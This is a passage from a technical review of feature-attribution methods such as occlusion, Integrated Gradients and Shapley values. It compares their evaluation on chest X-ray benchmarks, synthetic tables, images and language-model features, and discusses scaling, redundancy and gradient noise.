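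MedFocus's success is therefore evidence for occlusion with large, meaningful patches. The ordinary occlusion in the comparison used patches of 8 by 8 pixels on images of 224 by 224, according to the paper. Its running time, about the same as another method's for 64 runs of the model, suggests that the patches were larger, but they would still be much smaller than a lung. Covering a small patch of a diffuse infection leaves the rest of the infection visible, just as removing feature 1 of the four-feature classifier leaves feature 2. Without a test of larger square patches, we can't tell how much of MedFocus's lead comes from following the anatomy and how much from the size of its patches.

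The datasets also favour MedFocus to different degrees. MedFocus takes its 11 regions from ImaGenome, which records findings by anatomical region, so the areas it can mark closely resemble the annotated ones. It scored 54.28 on ImaGenome, compared with 22.16 for occlusion. The regions in VinDR-CXR are much smaller, and there MedFocus scored 14.86 against 13.62. With another model, Lingshu-7B, the gap on VinDR-CXR was wider, at 26.66 against 20.12, but that test used only 41 samples. For small lumps in the lung, MedFocus tends to mark a whole lung, which helps a doctor little in locating them.

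The evaluation also lacks a control that boxes both lungs for every patient. MedFocus chose both lungs together for at least 48% of the direct answers on ImaGenome, so this simple rule might do well too. Xiong and colleagues show that blacking out the chosen region lowered the probability of the original answer to 0.22 on average, compared with 0.57 for a box of the same size elsewhere. This rules out that blacking out any box of that size has the same effect. It is weaker evidence that MedFocus chose correctly, because MedFocus picks the region with the largest effect.

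MedFocus's lead doesn't come from sharing a replacement value with the test, which does count clearly in its favour. Using the same editing tool as the benchmark often helps a method, but replacing the black boxes with RadEdit's edits lowered MedFocus's IoU to 32.27. That is still above the tuned scores of Integrated Gradients and occlusion.

### Which questions survive the filters

For direct answers, the share of questions that passed ranged from 1.4% for Qwen2.5-VL-3B on VinDR-CXR to 19.9% for MedGemma-4B on ImaGenome. The two MedGemma models account for 55% of the direct samples, so the average over all samples mostly reflects them.

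The filters also favour large findings. On ImaGenome, questions whose finding spans more than two anatomical regions make up 27.8% of the original set but 44.7% of the samples that passed. A larger edit is more likely to change the answer and leaves less of the image for the background edits to disturb. This selection helps methods that mark large areas, including MedFocus.

This test is likely to exclude samples with redundant evidence. If a model can recognise a disease from either the marked region or a sign elsewhere, removing the marked finding doesn't change its answer, so the question fails. The test can also exclude samples with interactions, where the answer depends on both the finding and something outside the box. In the remaining samples, a single region comes closest to explaining the answer, which probably makes them easier for attribution methods than ordinary X-rays.

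No radiologist checked the edited images, either. Gurram's readers found many incomplete erasures, though mostly with a different editing tool. If RadEdit leaves the disease visible but adds an artefact, the artefact may cause the model to output "no". The background edits partly guard against this, since they show that not every edit changes the model's output. Gurram's controls are stricter because they repeat the edit with the same shape and tool elsewhere in the image, or in a ring around the lesion.

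### A patch-by-patch test

Sadanandan and Behzadan tested heatmaps without an image-editing model by covering each of the 256 patches of an X-ray with grey, one at a time, and recording how much the model's preference for its answer changed. They compared these changes with the heatmaps of three versions of MedGemma-4B. For Integrated Gradients, the rank correlation between a patch's attribution and the size of the change was between −0.21 and −0.28, so covering a patch with a high attribution tended to change the preference less than average.

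Occlusion would have matched this standard almost perfectly, because the standard is an occlusion map. Covering one patch at a time also misses redundant evidence, so a low correlation wouldn't prove Integrated Gradients wrong. A negative correlation is harder to explain this way, and the correlations didn't become positive with other fill values. On MedGround-Bench, Integrated Gradients did slightly better than chance at finding the verified region. The results may differ because that benchmark, unlike this test, keeps only answers that depend on the marked finding.

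The study also reports that no heatmap from a vision-language model had more than 22% of its attribution inside radiologists' outlines. The controls were two ordinary X-ray classifiers, whose Grad-CAM maps matched the outlines better than shuffled maps did. But one classifier's maps had only 20.9% of their attribution inside the outlines, slightly less than the best vision-language result of 21.4%. The low vision-language percentages are therefore weak evidence that vision-language models are harder to explain than classifiers.

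Whether a model uses the marked evidence can also change between datasets. On VinDR-CXR, covering the radiologists' box affected the answer of CheXagent, a chest X-ray vision-language model, far more than covering a random region of the same size. On PadChest, the difference was too small to distinguish from zero.

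## Why a ranking from small tables may not hold for images or larger models

Katakam's synthetic tables have 20 columns, while a 224-by-224 image has 50,176 pixels. Tables and images also differ in how much their features repeat one another, in the networks trained on them, and in whether a feature means the same thing from one example to the next. Any of these differences could change a method's rank. It is hard to tell how much each matters because most studies that rank methods on tables use different tests from studies that rank them on images.

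### The number of features

Shapley sampling runs the model d + 1 times for each ordering of d features, so 100 orderings take 2,100 runs for 20 columns and about 5 million for 50,176 pixels. The number of runs the gradient methods need does not grow with the number of features.

The same 100 orderings also give worse estimates on an image, because more features share the same score. Suppose the score jumps from 0 to 1 once half the features are present, whichever they are. In each ordering, one feature gets the whole point, and every feature has an equal chance of being that one. Its Shapley value is 1/d, and after m orderings the standard error is √((d − 1)/m) times that value:

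| Features | Runs for 100 orderings | Error relative to the Shapley value | Runs to match the error for 20 columns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 columns | 2,100 | 44% | 2,100 |
| 196 patches | 19,700 | 140% | about 200,000 |
| 50,176 pixels | 5 million | 2,240% | about 13 billion |

If the score were a plain sum of the features, adding them in a single order would give exact Shapley values, so the number of model runs needed depends on how strongly the features interact. *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers* (Covert, Kim and Lee, 2022) found that KernelSHAP needed more than 100,000 runs to converge for a vision transformer with 196 patches. A faster exact algorithm is unlikely, since *ExplainerPFN* (2026) notes that exact SHAP values are intractable for general models, including neural networks.

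Grouping pixels into patches makes sampling feasible but changes what the attributions explain. For example, if three pixels each have the value 1, the logit is x1·x2·x3 and the replacement values are zeros, each pixel has a Shapley value of 1/3. If pixels 1 and 2 form one patch and pixel 3 forms another, each patch gets 1/2. Pixel 3 gains credit only because the other two now count as one feature. If the grid starts one pixel further along, pixel 1 may gain instead. Two studies could therefore report different Shapley values for the same X-ray and network because their grids differ.

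Covert and colleagues avoided most of the sampling by training a second transformer to produce the attributions in one pass. They trained it by comparing the summed attributions of a random set of patches with the change in class probability when only those patches are visible. Its attributions were about as accurate as those from 120,000 runs of KernelSHAP. They also proved an upper limit on the average error that rises only slowly with the number of features. However, the limit depends on the loss that the exact Shapley values would have, and nobody knows that loss for a real network.

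Researchers have tried similar shortcuts for tabular foundation models, which are networks pretrained on many synthetic tables that take a new table's training rows as input and make predictions without further training. Sena and Azevedo (2026), in *Real-Time Explanations for Tabular Foundation Models*, built one whose logit is a base value plus one number per column, and trained those numbers to approximate Shapley values. Explaining 50 rows took 0.06 seconds on average, compared with 610 seconds for KernelSHAP, and the two methods' attributions had a rank correlation of 0.95. Three slow tables account for most of KernelSHAP's average, but its median was still nearly two minutes.

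Sena and Azevedo checked the attributions only on tables with about ten columns or fewer, because KernelSHAP was too slow on wider ones. Their result therefore doesn't show that the attributions stay accurate on wider tables, where a fast method would help most.

Conditional removal scales even worse. In one approach from *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, the pretrained model receives up to 50,000 example rows, split among all the possible sets of visible columns. With 8 columns, each set gets about 197 rows. With 20 columns, there are over a million sets, so fewer than one in 20 would get a row.

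### Redundant pixels

Neighbouring pixels often carry the same information, so a network's prediction may not change until many of them are removed. Covert and colleagues removed random patches from images and found that predictions changed little when fewer than a quarter of the patches were missing, especially in photographs of large objects.

The four-feature classifier has one redundant pair. For something closer to an image, take 101 pixels with the value 1 and the logit

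s(x) = min(x1 + … + x100, 1) + 0.05·x101

with zeros as the reference input. The first 100 pixels contribute 1 point together, and the last contributes 0.05. Occlusion and Gradient times Input give each of the first 100 pixels zero. Integrated Gradients and exact Shapley values give each of them 0.01. All of these methods rank pixel 101 first, although the other region matters 20 times as much. With only two redundant features instead of 100, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values would give each of the pair 0.5 and rank both above the lone feature.

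This much redundancy also causes numerical errors. The sum of the first 100 pixels reaches the cap after 1% of the straight line from zero to the input. The usual 50-step version of Integrated Gradients takes its first gradient at 2%, so it misses the rise and assigns zero attribution to all 100 pixels. Shapley sampling with 100 orderings would assign zero to about 37 of them, because a pixel gets credit only when it comes before the other 99.

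Covert and colleagues compared several methods on photographs and on X-rays of bones and joints, using a classifier that they had fine-tuned to handle missing patches. The scores are areas under the curve of the class probability:

| Method | Photographs, deletion (lower is better) | Photographs, insertion (higher is better) | X-rays, deletion | X-rays, insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.808 | 0.950 | 0.537 | 0.890 |
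| Integrated Gradients | 0.930 | 0.967 | 0.796 | 0.897 |
| Occlusion of single patches | 0.917 | 0.969 | 0.694 | 0.926 |
| Learned Shapley values | 0.691 | 0.985 | 0.307 | 0.971 |
| Random order | 0.951 | 0.951 | 0.847 | 0.849 |

On photographs, occlusion barely beat a random order in the deletion test. Occlusion removes patches the same way the test does, which usually helps a method, so its poor result probably comes from removing only one patch at a time. The experiment didn't vary the redundancy among patches, though, so this explanation is unconfirmed. The learned Shapley values lead partly because they were trained with the same classifier and patch-removal method as the test.

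Table columns can be redundant too. Correlated genes caused similar problems for permutation importance in the cancer study by Zuo and colleagues. Redundancy is a matter of degree, and a table with 2,000 gene columns may be closer to an image than to Katakam's table of 20 independent columns.

### Noisy gradients

Heatmaps made from a single gradient often look grainy. One proposed reason is that the gradients of deep networks change erratically from one input to the next. In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) took untrained networks with one input and one output and computed the derivative at 256 evenly spaced input values. The derivative changed gradually in a network with one hidden layer, but with 24 layers it looked like white noise, so its value at one point did not help predict its value at the next.

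The explanation lies in how these networks produce a derivative. Their units output zero for negative values, and the derivative is a sum over all paths through the network whose units are active. Balduzzi and colleagues assume that each unit is active for half of all inputs and that two inputs share a quarter of the units. A unit that is active for one input is then active for the other half the time, and a path through L layers remains active with probability

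1/2^L

This is also the correlation between the gradients at the two inputs. It is 0.06 for four layers and about 0.00000006 for 24 layers.

Later architectures greatly reduced the problem. The skip connections in a ResNet alone raise the correlation to (3/4)^L for a network with L layers, which is still below 0.000001 at 50 layers. Adding batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's values across a batch of examples, makes the correlation fall only in proportion to 1/√L. The predicted correlation for a 100-layer network is then about 0.1, or 0.7 if the network also shrinks each layer's contribution to a tenth.

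It is uncertain whether shattered gradients explain noisy attributions. The proof covers untrained networks, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect training to reduce the effect. The formula also implies that small tabular networks are affected, since Katakam's four hidden layers would already reduce the correlation to 0.06.

Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, measured the graininess of gradient maps from trained networks. Depth had little effect, skip connections had a slight one, and batch normalisation made the maps much grainier. They analysed the pattern within one gradient map, whereas Balduzzi and colleagues had compared gradients at different inputs, so the two studies measured different things even though their results look opposite. Replacing the sharp corner in each unit's response with a smooth curve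 roughly halved the graininess in one network, although smoother networks were also less accurate.

Gradient maps were also smoother on the transformer ViT-B16 than on ResNet-50. But in the retraining test by Cai and colleagues, Integrated Gradients did well on ResNet-50 and almost failed on SwinT. SwinT is a different transformer from ViT-B16, but the contrast suggests that graininess isn't the whole explanation.

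### Layers that multiply and divide

Transformers also contain operations that many small tabular networks lack. Multiplication inflates Gradient times Input, as it did for features 3 and 4 of the four-feature classifier. Mehri and colleagues show that division has the opposite effect. For x1/x2 at the input (3, 2), the attributions are 1.5 and −1.5, which sum to zero although the score is 1.5. This affects the normalisation layers in transformers, but not batch normalisation after training, when batch normalisation divides by a fixed number.

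Mehri and colleagues tested the explanation by correcting different types of layer separately. They used FullGrad+, a method that adds up Gradient times Input over all the layers, and a deletion test where higher scores are better. On one transformer, the score was 48.0 with no corrections and 71.7 with all of them. Correcting every type of layer except normalisation raised the score only to 49.9. This is better evidence than a comparison between two architectures, because the network and its predictions stayed the same.

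With 50 steps, Integrated Gradients was also far from complete on large transformers. Across seven models, its attributions missed the correct total by an average of 6.2 points of the model's output. Gradient times Input, which does not guarantee completeness, missed the output by 8.3. On the largest CLIP model, however, Integrated Gradients had the larger error, at 8.2 compared with 1.3 for Gradient times Input.

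### Columns have fixed meanings

A table column such as "age" holds the same feature in every row, so Katakam could average the attributions of a whole table into one ranking and remove the same columns from every row. Photographs don't have this consistency, because a pixel near the top left may show sky in one and fur in the next. A pixel ranking averaged over many photographs would mostly reflect where photographers place the subject.

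The difference also affects methods that learn from the whole dataset. AGOP-IxG, for example, uses an average over all the training rows, which on photographs would mix pixels that show unrelated things. Replacing a value with its mean also has a different effect, since it gives a typical patient's value in a table but usually a shade of grey in an image.

Klein and colleagues criticise earlier comparisons for ignoring the nature of the input data, but how much a ranking depends on features having fixed meanings is still conjecture. Medical scans probably lie between tables and photographs in this respect. The heart and lungs appear in roughly the same place on most chest X-rays, which helps explain why an average of experts' marks beat nearly every attribution method in Arun and colleagues' pneumonia test. Methods that average over patients may therefore work better on chest X-rays than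 on photographs.

### Features inside a language model

The features of a language model can be its input words or quantities inside the network. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) studied internal quantities in GPT-2 Small, which has 124 million parameters and is much larger than a typical tabular network but tiny by current standards. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the activity in one layer as a list of 32,768 values, most of them zero. Ideally, each value corresponds to one recognisable pattern in the text.

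They then trained two classifiers on these features to separate positive from negative film reviews. One was linear. The other was a small network with 32 hidden units, which used 116 of the features. They computed attributions of each classifier's logit, with the average of 100 training sentences as the reference input. To test the attributions, they raised each of the 116 features inside GPT-2 and recorded the change in its preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word. The table shows the rank correlation between the size of the attributions and the size of these changes:

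| Method | Linear classifier | Small network |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.256 | 0.279 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.256 | 0.278 |
| Gradient times (input − reference input) | 0.256 | 0.197 |

The tie is expected for a linear classifier. On the small network, the methods' rankings correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80, well above their correlations with the changes in GPT-2. Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that agreement between methods is not evidence of faithfulness.

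That conclusion is right, but the low correlations are weak evidence of how well the methods explain a classifier, because the attributions describe the two added classifiers while the test measures GPT-2. The attributions are exact for the linear classifier, so attribution error can't explain the gap between 0.256 and 1. The gap may come from the difference between the classifier and GPT-2.

Their test of direction also has a problem because they averaged signed attributions over 2,000 sentences. For the linear classifier, this average is a feature's weight times the difference between the feature's mean in those sentences and its mean in the 100 reference sentences. Both groups are random samples of the same reviews, so the sign of the difference is mostly chance. It is therefore unsurprising that the averaged attributions had a correlation of only −0.05 with the direction of the changes.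 The classifier's weights, which are its derivatives, had a correlation of 0.41. A derivative suits this test better than a contribution because the effect of raising a feature depends on the slope.

Another experiment tested SHAP on text edited either by adding a clause with a clear sentiment to a neutral sentence or by deleting the only sentiment word. SHAP distinguished the changed features from others fairly well after an addition, scoring 0.79, where 0.5 is chance. It scored only 0.52 after a deletion, probably because deletion sets features to zero. Most of these features are usually zero, so a feature at zero is close to the reference input and gets little attribution.

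### Training models on masked inputs

Removing a word or a patch is a fairer test if the model has learned to handle missing inputs. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* argues that developers should train for this from the start, and gives the example of Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. Its training masks a random share of the words, from none to all, and the model has to restore them. Masking a word later therefore produces the kind of input the model was trained on. A word's attribution is the drop in the output's logit when it is masked, so the method is a form of occlusion.

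The paper also argues that gradients predict the effect of removing a word only if the model is nearly linear between the inputs with and without that word, which ordinary training does not encourage.

Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark score of open models of similar size, which used 2 to 16 times as much compute. This result suggests that this kind of training need not ruin a model's performance. However, masking one word at a time misses redundant evidence.

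Fine-tuning can do something similar for existing models. Covert and colleagues fine-tuned vision transformers to reproduce their original predictions when random patches were missing. Without this step, predictions got worse as more patches were removed, and different ways of removing patches gave different results. After fine-tuning, setting patches to zero worked about as well as making the network ignore them. Fine-tuning might therefore reduce the dependence on replacement values that Picard and colleagues found, but Covert and colleagues compared predictions here, not rankings of methods.

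The attributions then explain the fine-tuned network rather than the original. Ideally, the fine-tuned network outputs the average of the original network's predictions over all images that share the visible patches. This amounts to conditional removal, so patches that the original network ignores can receive credit.

### What does carry over

The mathematical results hold for any number of features, including the contribution methods' agreement on linear models and the zero gradients that saturation causes.

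Some findings are also consistent across data types. Integrated Gradients and Gradient times Input were almost tied on two of Katakam's three synthetic tables. They were also close on ImageNet photographs in the deletion test by Mehri and colleagues, with averages of 32.1 and 30.7 across seven large transformers, compared with 25.4 for a random order. Integrated Gradients was ahead on five of the seven. On Katakam's two real tables, all five methods scored so similarly that there was hardly any ranking to compare with results on other data.

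The evidence on whether rankings hold across architectures is mixed. Kowsar and colleagues found that ranks depended strongly on the network, while Klein and colleagues found them mostly stable. Covert and colleagues report that their main results held for four sizes of the same transformer. In their deletion test, the learned Shapley values ranked first on both photographs and X-rays, followed by the gradient, occlusion and Integrated Gradients. The order in their insertion test was also the same for both image types, but the gradient ranked last of the four. For these methods, changing the test altered the ranking more than changing from photographs to X-rays did.
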